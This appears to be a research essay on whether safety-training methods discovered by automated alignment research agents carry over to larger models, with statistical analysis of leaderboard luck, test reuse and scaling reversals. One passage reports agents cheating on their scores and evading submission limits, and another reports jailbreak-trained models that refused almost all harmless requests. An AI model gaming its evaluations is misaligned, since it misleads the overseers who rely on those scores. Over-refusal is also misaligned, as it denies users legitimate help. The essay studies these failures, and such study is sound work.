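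The two percentages also come from the kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. It could try dozens of datasets and keep whichever did best in Petri, while nothing in the study suggests that Anthropic chose the released model that way. A fairer comparison would test both models with an evaluation that wasn't used in the search. The result is still impressive because it means that an agent can quickly make a near-frontier model behave much better in audits, but, like the two open-model runs, it is not evidence of transfer.

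In one respect, the Opus result fits poorly with a finding from a small model. On sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, Chen and colleagues found that agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the headroom, whatever data they used, while agents that could also change the training objective closed 26%. On Opus, Sonnet 5 could change only the data, yet it closed 65% of the gap. The two experiments used different tests, and the fixed training method may also have been different, so the results do not clearly contradict each other. But someone relying on the small-model finding might not have tried a data-only search on Opus.

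### Why these methods carried over when the Sonnet 4 method did not

The August methods kept working on larger models, while the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 in April produced no clear gain. Neither team tested why the outcomes differed, so the explanations below are conjecture, though some have more support than others.

The simplest explanation is that the August test was easier. The larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the benchmarks and style of training stayed the same. In April, the researchers changed the model, the data and the training infrastructure together, so the method could fail for more reasons.

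The two tasks also require different things of the model. EM posterior labelling needs an untrained student to have clear preferences between answers, and Sonnet 4's were too weak. The deception program requires much less, since the model only has to answer properly when it isn't under pressure. Larger models usually know more, so they should meet that requirement at least as well as small ones. The August programs also used finished assistants that could write full answers, whereas the April researchers asked a pretrained model to choose between two letters. This explanation fits the weak margins Wen and colleagues observed, and it seems the most likely of the three to matter.

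Optimising for several benchmarks at once may also have helped. The April agents optimised a single chat task, while the August agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the winning methods mostly failed to generalise to the others. This is direct evidence that using several benchmarks helps methods generalise to new tests on the same model, but it is only a guess that it also helps them work on a different model.

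Two fairly small experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One is to run EM posterior labelling on an open student model of about 14 billion parameters, with the original chat data. If it still works, a modest increase in size did not cause the failure. The other is to run the deception program that agents developed on Gemma-2-2B, unchanged, on the early version of Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues had both the program and the model, but the Opus trial they describe began with a new search.

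## How much of a reported gain comes from the search itself?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score in the August study is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. The size of the bias depends on the number of methods, the size of the tests and how much the methods really differ. A search can also find methods that really do improve results on one test but not elsewhere.

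### The best of many noisy scores

Let τᵢ be the true gain of method i and sᵢ its measured gain, so that sᵢ = τᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages zero. The search reports the method w with the highest measured gain. Then

E[s_w] ≥ max τᵢ ≥ E[τ_w]

The gain reported for the highest-scoring method is too high on average whenever noise can change which method wins. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The highest score is at least the score of the truly best method, so on average it is at least that method's true gain, and the winner's true gain can't exceed the best method's.

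Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that do nothing, and an evaluator scores each one on 200 yes-or-no questions. For a model that truly gets half the questions right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these useless methods will appear to gain about 9 points. If the original model scored 50%, that is almost a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

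The best score among useless methods rises only slowly as more are tried. Ten would give a best score about 5 points above zero, and 1,500 would give about 12. Test size matters more, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The benchmarks in the August study have around 200 test examples on average, but Chen and colleagues accepted some with as few as 25. With 25 questions, the standard error is 10 points, and the best of 150 useless methods would appear to gain about 26 points.

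Two training runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different models, so a method can score well partly because of a lucky run. Testing the winning model on new questions corrects for a lucky choice of test questions, but not for a lucky training run. Someone who wants to use the method on another model needs its average effect over many runs, and only retraining with new seeds can measure that.

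### Similar methods and several benchmarks

The 9-point figure assumes that the 150 errors are independent, which they rarely are. All the methods start from the same model and face the same questions, so an unusually easy set of questions raises every score together. Shared luck of this kind doesn't help one method beat another. If ρ is the correlation between any two methods' errors, the expected size of the spurious gain falls to

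2.65 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error of one score. With a correlation of 0.75, the 9 points become a little under 5. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, make the same general point about machine-learning benchmarks.

The August agents' methods were often very similar. In one experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues sorted every proposal into eight families and measured the variety in bits, where three bits would mean the agents used all eight equally. By the second half of the searches, the variety was about 0.4 bits, even when each agent started from a different human idea. The effective number of independent attempts was therefore probably well below 150.

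Scoring on several benchmarks also reduces the gain that comes from the search, particularly if the score is a geometric mean of the gains that falls to zero when any benchmark fails to improve. With three benchmarks, only one useless method in eight will improve on all of them by chance. If each benchmark has 200 questions and the errors are independent, the best score among 150 useless methods is about 5 points with three benchmarks and about 3 with five. A lucky training run can raise the scores on all the benchmarks together, so the reduction is somewhat smaller in practice.

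For a model that starts at 50%, 5 points is 10% of the headroom. On tests of average size, luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain even the lowest winning score in August, which was 26% for sycophancy. It may still have added several points to each winner's score.

Small differences between searches are much less reliable. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup to see which ones mattered, the best sycophancy score fell by about six points without the shared forum and nearly nine without the literature review. But they report that repeating the same search could change its result by more than either of these drops.

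### A corrected estimate

A simple correction pulls each score towards the average of the leaderboard. Suppose that the methods' true gains vary around a mean m with variance V, and that the measurement error has variance σ². If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a method's true gain is

corrected gain = m + [V / (V + σ²)] × (s − m)

The variance of the scores on a leaderboard is V + σ², where V comes from real differences between methods and σ² comes from noise between runs of the same method. The share that comes from real differences is therefore V / (V + σ²). Researchers can estimate σ² by training and scoring a few methods several times each, then subtract it from the variance of all the scores to estimate V.

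Suppose the average gain is 4 points, the true gains have a standard deviation of 5, and the error has a standard deviation of 3.5. Then V is 25, σ² is about 12, and true differences between methods account for about two-thirds of the total variance. The best of 150 methods will score about 20, and the corrected estimate is 4 + (2/3 × 16), or about 15, so about a quarter of the winner's reported gain is luck. If the true gains had a standard deviation of only 2, the best score would be about 15 and the corrected estimate about 7, so more than half of the reported gain would be luck. If all the methods were equally good, V would be zero and the best estimate for the winner would be the average.

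The formula needs a reasonable model of the true gains, which are harder to model when agents run the search. Later methods build on earlier ones, so a single mean for the whole leaderboard may be too low for methods found near the end of the search. The formula would also shrink the estimated gain from a genuine breakthrough too much if nearly everything else on the leaderboard was mediocre. It is most useful as a quick check on whether the leader's margin could be luck before paying for new training runs.

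### Using the same test again and again

AARs use earlier scores to design the next method. This feedback can in principle inflate the reported gain far more than picking the best method from a list fixed before the search began, which is the case considered so far.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (kept apart to check the result), each with 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label. Nothing in the data could predict the labels, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those whose correlation in the holdout data had the same sign and at least a minimum size. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63%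 on the holdout set.

Each of the 500 variables had a chance correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Adding them up multiplies this small signal by 500, while the noise grows only by √500, or about 22. The total is about a third of a standard deviation in the right direction, enough to get 63% of the labels right. Picking the best of 10,000 useless classifiers fixed in advance, instead of combining chance correlations, would give a score of only about 52% on a holdout set of this size.

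*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the general worst case, in which a designer who sees the scores of all earlier models can inflate the i-th model's score on N questions by an amount proportional to √(i/N). If the list of models is fixed in advance, the inflation grows far more slowly, roughly as √(ln i / N).

Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' remedy, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout data. For each result, it compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the holdout score is similar. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting. An AAR's methods don't usually train on benchmark questions, so a version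 for AARs would need two samples of each benchmark, one for ordinary feedback and one accessed only through Thresholdout.

Dwork and colleagues also give an argument based on description length. If all the feedback an analyst has received fits in k bits, it can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next steps, so it multiplies the chance of a misleading result by at most 2ᵏ. For a test with 200 yes-or-no questions, the guarantee against a 10-point error disappears after about six bits, fewer than it takes to record one score rounded to the nearest percentage point. With 10,000 questions, it lasts for about 290 bits. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this link between compression and overfitting to AI research agents, and examines why they overfit so little in ordinary research.

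In practice, people seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. An earlier paper by Dwork's group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), had cited Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, as clear evidence of the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) then checked 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would have been clearly lower.

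Roelofs and colleagues found that repeated submissions to machine learning contests mostly did not inflate public scores. In contests scored on accuracy, public and private scores nearly matched, even with up to 35,000 submissions. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the typical effect was under one percentage point. The few large gaps came from contests with flawed data splits or very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

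This is reassuring about large tests, but a typical benchmark in the August study was about fifty times smaller than that minimum. Alignment tests also often have just two outcomes, such as complying or refusing, which makes them easier to overfit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that overfitting is harder when a test has many possible answers.

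More recent work on automatic tuning also finds modest effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of runs, further tuning on a validation set never led to a worse final choice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language datasets. For each type of model, they tried 30 random settings, then compared the test scores of the setting that did best on the test set and the setting that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a large image dataset and by up to 2.8 points on the smallest language dataset. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

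When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the models hardly changed. When they gave only one model this advantage, it overtook its rivals in 18 of 40 cases. One side also had an advantage in the August study's comparison of AAR methods with human ideas. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced alignment researchers, covering seven of the faults, and for each fault compared the best human idea with the best of about 150 AAR methods. The AAR method won all seven times, but some of its advantage came from having far more chances to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

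An agent can also learn from earlier scores, which random search can't, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that learn this way could overfit more. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, reports some evidence of this from MLE-bench, a benchmark on which agents enter old Kaggle contests. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to repeated use of the validation data, gaming of self-reported scores and bugs. But the gap overstates the loss from choosing by validation score, because choosing the highest test score also benefits from luck on the test.

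Gaming is a separate source of false gains, and it occurred in both of Anthropic's AAR studies. In the August study, the researchers' monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Only one of these reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a headline result. The monitor may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores could be harder to catch. In the April study, Wen and colleagues found that limiting scored submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

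### Searching on a single benchmark

Testing a method on new questions from the same benchmark can show whether its gain was luck, but not whether the method works only on that kind of question. Chen and colleagues checked for the second problem by giving some teams of AARs only one benchmark to improve.

The first team worked on prompt injection. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark it was optimising, far too much to be luck. The same method made the model worse on a second prompt injection benchmark, where it closed −11.9% of the headroom, and barely changed it on a third, where it closed 2.0%.

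The researchers then ran a larger version on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight AARs, each using a different benchmark. Together, the teams trained and scored 453 methods on Phi-4-mini.

| Benchmark the team optimised | Headroom closed by the median AAR's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers tested each team's winner on three measures that the team had not optimised, one of which was whether the model still answered harmless requests. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure rose and two fell, so the changes partly cancelled out in the averages, but there was no general improvement in resisting jailbreaks.

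A single benchmark can also reward a model for refusing everything. The methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the methods they accepted. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58%. Without a separate check on harmless requests, the leaderboards would have favoured the rejected methods.

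These experiments are the August study's strongest evidence that large gains from a search may not carry over even to another test of the same fault on the same model. Neither shrinkage nor Thresholdout would have detected the problem, because both estimate performance on more questions of the same kind. The main searches used several benchmarks, and their winners did improve on unseen ones, so Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

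### Leaderboard rank and audit scores

Even with several benchmarks, a higher leaderboard rank may stop indicating much improvement. The table lists Petri audit results for methods against deception and prompt injection, ordered by leaderboard rank. The researchers audited each method in 100 conversations, and lower ratings are safer.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
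| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the method from the middle improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the 95% intervals are about ±0.6, which is wider than the gap between the two methods.

Chen and colleagues treat this levelling off as an open question because they audited so few methods, but they offer three possible explanations. Past some point, doing better on the benchmarks may no longer affect behaviour in open conversation. The small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. The benefit may also keep growing, but too slowly for an experiment of this size to detect. The winner's curse could contribute in any of these cases, because part of the winner's lead over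 the middle of the leaderboard is luck, which shouldn't improve its audit score.

If the levelling off is real, the later part of a search mostly improves the scores rather than the methods, and the extra computing would be better used to audit several good methods. To find out whether it is real, researchers would need to audit many more methods in the upper half of the leaderboard.

### When an internal score stopped tracking an external one

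A similar divergence appeared in Amazon's work on a much larger model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that trained a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family for a public contest on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents trained versions of the model. One kept the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then used the results to rewrite the instructions for the next round. The system used an internal test to guide its search and could also see its score on the contest's public leaderboard.

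| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In the third, the agents focused on equation puzzles, the model's weakest area, and raised its accuracy there from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. The overall internal score reached 0.93 to 0.94, while the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

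The system compared the two scores after each round, which exposed the gap. It also tried the opposite change, giving equation puzzles less weight in training. This lowered the internal score on those puzzles but not the leaderboard score. Together, the two changes showed that equation puzzles weren't holding back the leaderboard score. For the fourth round, the system stopped asking the agents for the highest internal score and told them to rebalance the puzzle types and treat internal gains as suspect unless the leaderboard score also rose. The internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86, one point behind the best human entry.

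The agents found where the internal score had gone wrong, and Shi and colleagues present this as the system's discovery about its own measurements. But people had written fixed rules requiring the system to treat the leaderboard as the authority and to watch the gap between the two scores. An AAR with only an internal score would have had no such warning. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The last gain was only one point, on a leaderboard the system had consulted throughout the search, so some of it may be luck.

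## Why can a real gain shrink or reverse as the model grows?

A method's gain on a small model may be real, and hold up on new test questions, on new benchmarks and after retraining with new random seeds, yet still shrink or reverse in a larger model or a longer training run. This is because the effect τ(a, y; ψ) is specific to one recipe ψ, which includes model size and training length, and either can be an effect modifier.

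Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, where researchers often test the same change at several model sizes. They usually measure loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token (fragment of text) that comes next. Alignment methods are mostly applied after pretraining and aim to change behaviour. The pretraining results are therefore better evidence of how model size can change an effect than of how much it will change the effect of any particular alignment method.

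### How often human researchers' ideas carry over

Researchers have proposed many modifications to the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline, keeping training settings fixed. Most gave no meaningful improvement, and those that did were mainly small changes, ideas from the same codebase, or designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly. To check for their own errors, the team wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the baseline.

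That test moved ideas to a new codebase and new tasks, but not to a larger model. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) also increased the model size in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, with the same data and settings for each, and compared them on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two were clearly better than the baseline.

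With one of those two, HybridNorm, training then broke down in all three runs at 3 billion parameters, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The larger model has 28 layers instead of 24, and HybridNorm lets the signals inside the network grow with depth, so the four extra layers were probably enough to make training unstable. Different settings might have prevented this. The gain didn't fade gradually, so the results at 1.2 billion parameters showed no sign of the failure.

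The other results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging. Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their order changed a lot, though, and the one that had been best came second to last. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have inflated all seven gains. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since repeated runs at 1.2 billion had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. In this study, then, results from the small model predicted fairly well whether a change would help, but they were a poor guide to which change would help most, which is mainly what an AAR's leaderboard is used to decide.

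### Tuning matters less in larger models

An AAR's method usually comes with its own learning rate (how far the parameters move at each update), number of steps and mix of data. Part of the method's gain may come from these settings rather than the idea behind it. That part tends to shrink as the model grows, because larger models are easier to tune.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen settings. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of loss) of the best achievable result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of ten random settings is this good therefore rises from 56% to 96%. A careful search can easily beat a careless baseline at the smaller size, but it has little left to add at the larger size,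 where even the careless baseline is quite likely to be near the best already.

Sensitivity to settings doesn't always fall much as models grow. It fell only slightly in transformers that used post-norm, an older arrangement of the layers. Large models can still fail badly with the wrong settings. Zhang and colleagues found that settings tuned on a 7-billion-parameter model badly damaged one with 8 billion.

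Poorly tuned baselines have inflated many published claims about optimizers, the rules that turn each batch of training data into changes to the parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the optimizer most language models use, with ten alternatives, several of which their developers had described as twice as fast. But changing only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline could make it twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast.

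Even this smaller advantage shrank as the models grew. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, and at that size they no longer improved average scores on downstream tests. Better tuning of AdamW at the larger size can't explain this decline, because Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned it carefully at the small sizes too.

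### The best settings move with size

The decline may have another cause, which is that the alternatives' own settings were slightly wrong for the larger models.

Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the layer before. If the network becomes four times as wide, the sum has four times as many terms. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so steps of the same size change the sum about four times as much. With AdamW, the learning rate in the middle layers should therefore be inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 is best at a width of 512, the rule gives 0.001 at a width of 2,048. Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is a set of such rules for all the layers. Researchers use it to convert settings tuned on a small model for use in a large one, which they call hyperparameter transfer.

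The right scaling rule depends on the optimizer. Muon, an alternative to AdamW, already controls the overall size of each update, so its learning rate in the middle layers should stay the same as the network widens. Qiu, Chen and colleagues tuned Muon and two related optimizers at 190 million parameters and scaled them up to 1.4 billion in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). With the right rules, all three were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at every size. When the team scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion fell below 1.1 times, close to the decline that Wen, Hall and colleagues had measured.

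The two studies disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow, and the later one checked its settings better. Wen, Hall and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, but they tested the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. In the later study, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) in their larger models, for all four optimizers, and found no better settings. Small errors matter a great deal because loss falls so slowly as computing power increases that a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in the computing needed. The studies also used different data and lengths of training, so the settings may not explain the whole disagreement.

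Hyperparameter transfer often works well. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), researchers tuned separate settings for each part of a 50-million-parameter network, then used them to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 420 times as much compute. The larger model reached the same loss 27% faster than with the best settings shared by the whole network. µP may not be necessary for good transfer. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that a single change to the standard setup makes its settings transfer about as well as they do with µP.

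The theory guarantees less than these successes suggest. It implies that under µP the best settings stop changing as width approaches infinity, but, as *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out, it doesn't predict how quickly they settle. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly in the early part of training unless weight decay changes as well. Even if a method's best settings on the small model were also its best on the large one, the method could still lose to the baseline on the large model. These studies also trained their models from scratch, whereas an AAR usually briefly continues training a model that somebody else has already trained.

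### Ranking datasets with small models

Many AAR methods are largely recipes for building a dataset, so it matters whether experiments on small models can distinguish good datasets from bad ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a public pretraining dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

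A simplified calculation shows how a gain can reverse. One small training step with learning rate η changes the test loss by roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well the training data pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the test, and b measures the harm from overshooting. If dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 5, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 3, then at η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, because B tolerates larger steps even though A has the more useful content.

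A company will tune the learning rate for whichever dataset it chooses, so it needs to know which dataset is best after tuning. Wang and colleagues propose training the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, which makes the overshooting term negligible. They ranked 23 pretraining datasets this way and compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was above 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. When the small model used the usual learning rate, many datasets ranked very differently on the two models.

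This remedy takes little compute and has good evidence behind it, but the evidence is about loss on general text. The study did not rank datasets by their effect on sycophancy or deception. In a half-hour fine-tune, a tiny learning rate might change such behaviour too little to rank the datasets.

### Abilities that small models lack and help that large ones don't need

Some methods work only if the model already has a certain ability. In an invented example, three models learn to review every answer before giving it, and each model then answers 1,000 questions. The review fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones.

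| Model | Wrong before review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Medium | 200 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Large | 20 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The small model can't recognise its own mistakes well enough to benefit from reviewing its work. The medium model can, and it has many mistakes to fix. The large model is the best reviewer of the three but has few mistakes left to fix. An AAR that searched for methods on the small model would drop this one, and an AAR that searched on the medium model would overestimate its gain in production.

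How much the gain appears to shrink also depends on the measure. From the medium to the large model, the gain falls from 80 answers to six. As a share of the headroom, which is how the August study of ten alignment faults measured it, the gain falls only from 40% to 30%. A company that wants to know how many bad answers its users will avoid needs the number of answers, not the share.

A search on small models can therefore miss good methods as well as select ones that disappoint at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) warns that innovations whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in small tests, which makes them hard to identify before someone spends a lot on computing. HyperConnections, a way of linking a transformer's layers, could be an example. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it scored two points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and broke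 down at 3 billion, although its developers had reported benefits in a far larger model. The tested version lacked part of the original design, which may be why it failed. Missed methods are hard to count because researchers rarely scale up a method that did badly in small tests.

### What happened to agents' discoveries

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the training code of a small language model for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, model, and it trained 11% faster. The changes clearly transferred as a package, but this result doesn't show how many of them helped, since a few strong ones could have made up for several that did nothing or did harm.

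A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence over a longer period. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as quickly as possible. By March 2026, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half across 77 successive records, according to METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do. Four of those records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. Developers later used Muon, an optimizer from a person's early record, to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR mentions no such later use of the agents' four contributions, which included faster low-level code and a change to the learning rate. But these were much more recent, so developers had little time to adopt them.

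*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports reversals. The agent spent about ten weeks designing an image classifier, first with 5.8 million parameters and later with 22 million. Three of its early decisions about training turned out to be wrong for the larger model. The table gives the change in accuracy from turning on each technique.

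| Technique | 5.8 million parameters | 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (training towards less certain answers) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path (skipping random parts of the network) | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

Of the three reversals, only the one for drop-path was probably caused by the larger model. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the first two to the dataset, which changed at the same time from 10 kinds of object to 100. Model size can matter because all three techniques make it harder for a model to memorise its training data. A model too small to memorise much gains little from them and loses some of its capacity to learn, so they would plausibly start to help as the model grows. The agent carried all three decisions over to the larger model without questioning them, and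 began to recheck its settings only after people told it to.

### Longer training

Changing the length of training can reverse an effect even when the model stays the same size. In the benchmark Auto-Research Arena, an AI agent rewrites a short pretraining program, and each version trains a model for ten minutes. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026, *Auto-Research Arena*) used six of the winning programs and the original to train models from scratch for an hour each.

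The six winners did well for much longer than ten minutes, but all were behind the original by the end of the hour. Chen, Ge and colleagues describe the transfer as "substantial but not indefinite". One winner, from a search for programs that need less data, reached a certain loss after 30 minutes and 1.0 billion tokens. The original needed about 48 minutes and 1.8 billion tokens to reach the same loss. That winner stayed ahead until about minute 51, and three others until between minutes 42 and 46.

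They trace the reversal to the learning rate. Training programs usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss quickly but leaves the model learning very slowly afterwards. In two of the winners, the learning rate had reached its lowest value after 24 and 27 minutes. If the original program was still using a high learning rate at that point, part of the winners' lead came from having finished lowering theirs. Wen, Hall and colleagues likewise warn against comparing optimizers partway through training, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls.

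The ideas in the programs held up better in longer runs than the programs themselves. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and let it build a new program for one-hour runs. After an hour, the new program had a loss of 0.911 bits per byte, against 0.930 for the original, with the same number of parameters. The agent could adapt the ideas to the longer run, so this was partly a new search and not purely a test of transfer. Still, it suggests that when an AAR's exact code fails in a longer run, the idea behind the code may be worth trying again with new settings.

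### What a scaling law for an effect requires

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts the results of larger ones. A common form for the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

E is a floor on the loss, A sets how far above that floor small models start, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as models grow. To predict a method's effect at any model size, researchers need one curve for the baseline and another for the method, because the effect is the gap between them.

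Suppose both curves have a floor of 2, with N measured in tens of millions. The baseline has A = 4 and α = 0.30, and the method has A = 3.2 and α = 0.25.

| Parameters | Baseline loss | Loss with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6.00 | 5.20 |
| 100 million | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 10 billion | 2.50 | 2.57 |

The method helps a lot at 10 million parameters, makes almost no difference at 1 billion and does harm at 10 billion.

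Each curve has three unknown numbers, so fitting it takes at least three model sizes, and checking the fit takes a fourth. Each point must also come from a well-tuned model. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 settings the law was visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The baseline needs as much tuning as the method, or the gap between the curves will partly reflect the difference in tuning. For an AAR's method, a fair baseline would be a standard technique, such as fine-tuning on good answers, tuned with a similar number of attempts.

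The tuning is feasible because small runs take so little compute. If the data grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or about 65,000 at 4 million.

Predictions far beyond the data are still unreliable because they depend increasingly on the floor E, which is hard to estimate from small models. Lourie and colleagues compared post-norm with its modern replacement, pre-norm, at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and pre-norm was better over that range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, their curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, but when they used one floor for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. Wen, Hall and colleagues extended their curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. If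 Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters were a little off, as the later study suggests, that error also affected the prediction.

Scaling is harder to predict for alignment because test scores follow scaling laws less reliably than loss does. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale predictably. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one modification raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points. A scaling curve for an alignment method would have to track the behaviour itself, and it might not be smooth.

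The August study tested each alignment method at only two model sizes, too few to tell an effect that is levelling off from one about to reverse. Someone who saw only the first two rows of the table above would know that the gain was shrinking, but not that it would turn into a loss.

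## What does production training contain that a proxy task leaves out?

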